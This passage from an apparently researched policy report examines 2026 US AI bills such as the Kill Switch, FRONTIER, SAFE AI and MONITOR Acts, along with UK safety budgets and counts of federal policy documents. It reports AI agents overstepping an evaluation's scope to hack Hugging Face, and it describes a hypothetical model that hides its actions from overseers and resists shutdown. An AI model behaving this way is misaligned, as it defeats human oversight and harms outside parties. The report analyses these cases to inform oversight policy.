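The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can set a deadline for hiring auditors but cannot punish a company that misses it. Clayton may let the industry establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*), an idea similar to one Bloomberg reported in July. Such a body could write detailed rules faster than Congress, but whether it could expel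 or fine members would matter more for loss of control, since existing commitments fail mainly for lack of enforcement.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 21 July, the day OpenAI took responsibility, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a testing framework for frontier models and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require companies to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, contained a similar requirement.

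The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud-computing prices. The developer must also offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The test case would very probably meet the training-cost requirement. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, a training run of 2×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 140 million chip-hours, which costs more than $100 million at any rental price above roughly 72 cents per chip-hour. The developer's revenue of more than $1 billion meets the revenue requirement.

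The homeland security secretary could issue an emergency order after a "covered incident". Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the possible triggers, many of which describe specific forms of loss of control. An incident could qualify without causing harm if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, concealed its abilities or actions from monitoring, pursued a goal its developer never intended, or gained unauthorized access to its own weights. The government could also act if unintended conduct by an AI system caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

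The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell the company to restrict access or disable one capability, and order a full shutdown only if that was not enough. The company would carry out the order, because the government would not get direct control of the system. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, 20 times California's maximum for a single violation.

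But the Act might not have covered the breach that led to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes the bill's requirement that a covered incident occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in an internal evaluation that prompted them to attempt advanced exploitation. A covered system must also be offered to third parties, and one of the two models was unreleased.

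Some exemption of this kind is sensible, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and without one every successful test could become a federal incident. The exemption might not have covered OpenAI anyway. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the evaluation, so officials could argue that the agents left the structured test when they entered another company's systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model, had also already gone to some outside partners. Still, a company facing a shutdown order would certainly raise the exemption. A short amendment could settle the point by limiting the exemption to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

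The exemption probably protects the developer in the test case. The model conceals its actions from its overseers, which is one of the triggers, but it has done so only in tests. If engineers caught it doing this during ordinary use, the government could order the developer to restrict or suspend the model, even though it is weak at hacking and biology. No other American text covered so far allows that so clearly.

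Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that a government order would come in time to stop an intrusion, as he told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The July chronology supports him, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility. He also warns that companies will do only what the law requires instead of competing on safety. His objection about timing applies to the government's power to issue orders, and much less to the proposed requirement that companies keep a working shutdown mechanism, which Lieu says no law currently imposes. His objection about competition applies to any minimum standard and has to be weighed against what less careful companies would do without one.

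### FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR

The FRONTIER Act began as a broader set of rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for later substantial modifications, according to a summary from Trahan's office. These developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and undergo review by independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

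The July version would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said this version would have federalised the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override weaker state laws and keep stronger ones. The revision also adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by early December.

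For the test case, the reporting rules matter more than the power to stop a model, because a model that can do little with weapons or computer networks would hardly present an imminent catastrophe. The July version would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and three of the four kinds of incident would count even if they caused no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But the June draft on which the bill was based left out the state laws' clause on models that deceive their developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. Without such a clause, a developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

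The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards direct government testing. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release.

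Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of the new bills, partly because it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require specified levels of human oversight. The oversight requirement could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have used a rule like that against OpenAI.

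In the test case, the evaluators would have access to the model before its first internal use, so they would be better placed to notice the deception than any outside body described so far. They could keep the model off the market if the government's standards covered deception. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately after the law took effect, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that a very long wait given the pace of AI progress, though CAISI would need time to hire evaluators.

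Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations, not government staff, would do the testing. This puts the burden on the developer, whereas under FRONTIER the government has to find a catastrophic risk before it can stop a model. Licensing would help in the test case if the approval criteria covered deception, but the model would probably pass if they covered only weapons and hacking.

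| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act, draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for government action | A covered incident, such as resisting shutdown or hiding actions from monitors | Imminent catastrophic risk | Failure to meet safety standards, or serious and immediate danger | A planned release |
| Power to stop a model | Homeland security secretary can order limits or a shutdown | Commerce secretary can suspend development, release or internal use | Commerce secretary can block release or issue an emergency halt | No release without approval |
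| State law | Sponsor rejects a federal ceiling | Keeps stronger state laws | Keeps stronger state laws | Keeps stronger state laws |
| Test case | Probably exempt while the deception occurs only in tests | Audited, but probably not stopped | Evaluators could find the deception; release could be blocked | Depends on whether approval covers deception |

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, none of the three broad bills would override stronger state laws, so California, New York and Illinois could keep their rules and add to them.

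Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The agency would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Companies that broke the ban could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The pause would probably stop the developer in the test case whether or not its model counted as superintelligent. It could also stop work on many models that nobody had found to be dangerous. To pass the bill, its sponsors would need far more support in Congress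 than they had when they announced it.

### The midterms and the chip provisions

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Eleven bills from a package by Obernolte and Trahan had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January expires and has to be reintroduced. Lieu wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before then.

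The elections of 3 November made regulation more likely but not certain. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so even with every Democrat in favor, supporters would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership, which gives his bill a better chance of a vote.

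Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" for 56 percent of voters. The figure is weak evidence of a mandate on AI safety because the question combined two subjects, so voters angry about power bills would have given the same answer as voters afraid of losing control of AI. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which raise local objections about electricity, water and land.

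A competition measure may become law first, because members of both parties want to add chip-export restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding restrictions.

They were responding to allegations that restricted Nvidia chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, and to the administration's own approvals. By May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. The defence bill had not passed by early December, but leaders of both parties had agreed on the aim and found a bill to carry it. The bills on loss of control had no such agreement and no larger bill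 to carry them.

### Control failure or security failure?

Thierer made the clearest argument for treating the Hugging Face attack as a security matter. He said that a system was told to do something and did it by finding software vulnerabilities. He is right that OpenAI had asked its agents to hack and had switched off safeguards that might have stopped them. But OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, and Nairametrics reports that they exceeded the intended scope of the evaluation, so the attack was also a failure to follow instructions.

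Many members of Congress saw the problem as one of keeping control of AI. Moran said that stewardship means making sure "humans keep the capability to control the technology we build". Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, listed among his priorities AI systems that pursue objectives their operators did not intend. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted companies to report loss of control over autonomous agents in a separate category from dangerous hacking abilities. Supporters of competition also raised concerns about control. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the Republican Erin Houchin said that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment, then argued that staying ahead of adversaries required both innovation and guardrails.

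Other bills treated the same events as cybercrime. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the NSA access to their models before release. The reviews would look for abilities that enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, and the model in the test case would pass them. The Stop Rogue AI Act would mostly have NIST write guidelines for organisations that use agents, on how to track them, verify who built them and monitor what they do, although its name suggests a focus on misalignment. Two further bills would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. Victims would not need to know why the agent attacked, which would make it easier to sue but would teach officials little about misalignment.

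The executive branch leaned more towards security than Congress did. Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, and the accord defines the control problem largely as models entering systems without permission. That definition fits what happened in July, but it fits less well a model that stays inside its permitted systems and quietly gives its developer false results. The White House also kept competition at the centre of the Force's purpose, and Trump publicly treated the larger fear of AI takeover as absurd. His remarks do not describe the whole administration, however, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised out-of-control agents in the talks with China that month.

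After an emergency order under the proposed Kill Switch Act, a developer would have to preserve the model's weights and operational records, which investigators need to reproduce the behaviour and find its cause. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents and inform Congress's response. The accord has auditors check whether a company's controls work, but none of its four layers requires companies to let outsiders investigate why a model tried to get past those controls.

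## Budgets, staff and counts of policy texts, 2023 to 2026

Governments spend far more on building and adopting AI than on testing whether it is safe. UK AISI is probably the best-funded institute of its kind, yet it gets only about 12 percent of the money in Britain's main AI plan. Published budgets rarely separate safety spending on loss of control from safety spending on misuse. Policy texts are easier to sort. In a sample of 684 US federal documents, about three times as many mention cyberattacks and weapons as mention AI systems pursuing their own goals.

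### What the institutes receive

UK AISI had 23 technical researchers in early 2024. In a later profile, the AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. *Spending Review* (Barker 2025, Civil Service World) reports that in June 2025 ministers promised the institute £240 million as part of a £2 billion AI plan covering the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. If the institute's share covers the same years, it comes to £60 million a year, so it is probably largely the same money as the £66 million a year.

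The budget understates what the institute can use, because it also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of state computing facilities.

CAISI, the American counterpart, gets $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026. At about $1.33 to the pound, the British institute has nearly nine times as much. The NSA and the Energy Department also test models for some of the same dangers with their own money, part of it secret, so comparing the two budgets understates American concern about AI risks. But CAISI is the main American body that companies can go to with a model that deceives its overseers, and it has little to spend on that work. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*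 (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill.

Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. In May 2024 the European Commission planned more than 140 staff for its AI Office, but only one of the office's five units was for safety, so that total is a poor guide to how many people work on systemic risk.

### The part spent on alignment and control

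None of these totals separates loss of control from misuse. The British institute's profile gives seven examples of its research areas, including alignment, control, autonomy, cyber misuse and safeguards, but does not state the cost of any of them.

Its smaller grant programmes are just as hard to divide by purpose. The £5 million Challenge Fund, which the UK government announced in 2025, offers up to £200,000 per project. According to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said the fund would support work on resistance to misuse, human oversight of autonomous systems and strengthening society against emerging threats. Working out how much went to each would require a list of the grants and their sizes.

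The Alignment Project is the clearest exception, because it funds only alignment research. OpenAI's share of the £27 million is £5.6 million and the fund has other backers too, so British taxpayers' share is less than £21.4 million, which is about a third of UK AISI's budget for one year.

Britain's October 2026 announcement shows priorities more clearly, because ministers chose several programmes at once. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts the package at around £600 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) totals the individual items at £621 million, of which £415 million is for security. The breakdown below uses the amounts in Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

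| Programme | Amount | Share of security money |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity: AI laboratory (£100m), surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65m) | £165 million | 40% |
| Cyber defence: vulnerability centre (£70m), National Cyber Shield (£60m) | £130 million | 31% |
| UK AISI | £120 million | 29% |

Work on biological and cyber threats received 71 percent of the security money, after a summer in which AI agents broke into computers without being told to. UK AISI will also spend some of its share on misuse. This is fairly strong evidence that British ministers put misuse first when they have to choose.

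This budget comparison has two limits. First, a laboratory and a national defence network cost more than a team of researchers, and there may not be enough alignment researchers to spend £165 million well. Second, the cyber programmes would also help against misaligned agents, because fixing the flaws that the vulnerability centre finds in critical infrastructure would stop those agents from exploiting them.

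OpenAI and Anthropic offered the biosecurity work up to £200 million in credits for their models. The £415 million rightly excludes these credits, which are not public money and probably cost the companies less than their face value.

### One ratio, for Britain

The £2 billion plan of 2025 covers both safety and capacity, so the two can be roughly compared. Besides UK AISI, it pays for a twentyfold expansion of the state's AI computing resource, up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, university courses and fellowships, and AI adoption in public services.

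- UK AISI's share is 240 ÷ 2,000, or 12 percent.
- The rest is 2,000 − 240, or £1,760 million.
- The ratio of the rest to UK AISI is 1,760 ÷ 240, or about 7.3.

The government therefore planned to spend a little over £7 on AI capacity and adoption for every £1 on the institute.

The ratio depends heavily on which spending is included. The same spending review promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh University, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords about a £1.1 billion AI hardware plan, as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If neither sum is already part of the £2 billion, the ratio rises to (1,760 + 750 + 1,100) ÷ 240, or about 15. Adding October's extra £120 million to the institute's side lowers it to about 10.

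Adding up headline figures would give a much larger number, but the figures may overlap. The minister in the Lords gave a total of £1.6 billion for sovereign AI, but £500 million of it was for a fund that seems to be the Sovereign AI Unit from the 2025 plan. UKRI, Britain's largest public research funder, also has £1.6 billion for AI from 2026 to 2030, according to Greenberg, and that includes work for the department that runs UK AISI.

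Even the careful version of the ratio compares unlike things. The £500 million is a maximum. The state may recover the money it invests in companies, with a profit, but it doesn't recover what it spends on safety researchers' salaries. The budgets also cover different periods. The UK government's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) sets day-to-day spending until 2028-29 and capital spending until 2029-30. UK AISI's researchers also use some of the computers counted on the other side of the ratio.

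The institute's 12 percent share of the plan is too high as a measure of concern about loss of control, because much of its work is on misuse. A quarter of its posts since the change of name (18 of 72) were mainly about loss of control. If spending followed the same proportion, loss of control would get £60 million, or 3 percent of the plan. Posts are a poor guide to spending, so this is only an order-of-magnitude guess.

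Elsewhere the imbalance looks larger, though the sums are harder to compare. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed research, while overall federal research funding was set to decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge is 500 times CAISI's reported annual budget, but it may cover several years. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, partly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as shortages of chips for cars. Canada's 2024 budget included C$2 billion over five years for AI computing, 40 times the amount for its safety institute over the same period.

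The EU's InvestAI initiative, announced at the Paris summit, has the largest but least useful headline figure. The Commission aims to "mobilise" €200 billion, most of it from private investors. That target is not comparable with the public money spent on salaries in the AI Office's safety unit.

### What 684 federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, by researchers working with the MIT AI Risk Initiative, is the most detailed count of policy texts on these risks. It covers 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents from the AGORA database whose latest major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on 24 kinds of risk. A score of 1 meant no mention, 2 meant a brief mention, and 3 required explicit measures or procedures, typically in at least a paragraph.

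| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 (9%) | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Interactions between AI agents | 9 (1%) | 1 |

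The fourth and sixth rows come closest to misuse and misalignment, respectively. About three times as many documents mention misuse as mention misalignment, and nearly five times as many contain detailed measures on it. About 26 percent of the documents that mention misalignment contain detailed measures, compared with 43 percent for cyberattacks and weapons.

The researchers suggest that documents cover risks in more detail when those risks fit an established regulatory category, such as privacy or computer security. Biden's 2024 memorandum, which set deadlines for tests of weapons and hacking abilities, may be an example. Only nine of the documents touched on the danger in the bottom row. Six months after the sample ends, it occurred when OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face through a message board.

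The "Competitive dynamics" row covers the dangers of a race, so a document that only argues for America to win should not count, though a language model could easily mislabel it. The row's 251 documents therefore don't measure competition as an aim. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunctions, so it can't be assigned to either misuse or misalignment. "Loss of human agency" includes both the gradual route to loss of control, in which people hand key decisions to AI, and milder effects on people's independence.

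The study's appendix also appears to swap two descriptions. The one printed under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" is about cyber and CBRN weapons, and the one under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" is about fraud. The table above is correct if only the descriptions were swapped, but if the counts were swapped too, 160 documents mention cyberattacks and weapons, not 112. In either case, many more documents mention misuse than misalignment.

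### How far to trust the counts

The researchers have not established the error rate, which matters most for the rare categories. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents, after which the researchers chose one model to classify more than 950. The MIT AI Risk Initiative relies on spot checks while a systematic validation study is under way. It has found that the model tends to mark a document as covering a risk when the text merely contains governance language. The initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the results for one category, "governance failure", are unusable.

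A small error rate could greatly change the figure for misalignment. If the model wrongly found misalignment in 3 percent of the roughly 650 documents that don't discuss it, about 20 of the 38 mentions would be false. The same error rate would matter much less for security weaknesses, which had 332 mentions. Since the known bias is towards overcounting, the real number of documents that discuss misalignment may be lower than 38.

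The study gives a narrow document the same weight as a major executive order, and a proposal the same weight as a law. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, learnbydoingwithsteven's newsletter summary of the wider MIT project, reports that only 44 percent of the texts classed as binding law were in force, while 43 percent were defunct. Counts of state bills have the same problem on a larger scale. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state legislatures considered over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to rogue AI. Such a count gives California's SB 53 the same weight as a law on deepfakes, though SB 53 does far more to address loss of control.

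The choice of documents can even reverse the ranking. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores 21 instruments from 0 (risk not addressed) to 3 (provisions with enforcement). Alignment and control score highest, averaging 1.04, compared with 0.73 for security and conflict. Its sample includes AI companies' own safety policies, which provide the strongest coverage of frontier risks, while the MIT sample consists of federal documents, many of them about how agencies should use ordinary AI. The two results can both be right, because frontier companies write much more about controlling their models than the federal government does.

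The MIT researchers also used a survey of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable different sectors are to each risk. The survey is useful for finding gaps in the rules, but the respondents were chosen for their expertise, so their answers do not show what the officials who write the documents believe.

### Counting words in the Action Plan

A word search does not rely on the language model's judgment, but it introduces its own errors. The table shows counts for three groups of terms in the full introduction, excluding footnotes, and all 30 section headings of the 2025 US Action Plan, as published by the White House. The search also counts longer forms of each term, so "misus" matches both "misuse" and "misused".

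| Search terms | Introduction | Section headings |
|---|---|---|
| Control: "control", "align", "oversight" | 0 | 4 |
| Misuse: "misus", "malicious" | 2 | 0 |
| Competition: "race", "dominance", "compet" | 11 | 0 |

The introduction gives a fair picture of the plan, although one of the 11 hits refers to the space race. The headings are misleading, because three of the four hits that seem to show a concern with control are competition measures. Two of these are about export controls, including "Strengthen AI Compute Export Control Enforcement", and the third, "Align Protection Measures Globally", is about getting allies to adopt similar restrictions. Only "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" is about controlling AI.

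The search also misses misuse in the White House's headings "Invest in Biosecurity" and "Bolster Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity", because they don't name anyone who might do harm. Sorting the plan's actions by subject avoids both mistakes.

Counting the same terms gives more reliable results for the Bletchley and New Delhi Declarations. The Bletchley Declaration uses "control" and "alignment" as a safety researcher would expect, and the count of zero for "control" and "misuse" in the New Delhi Declaration is accurate.
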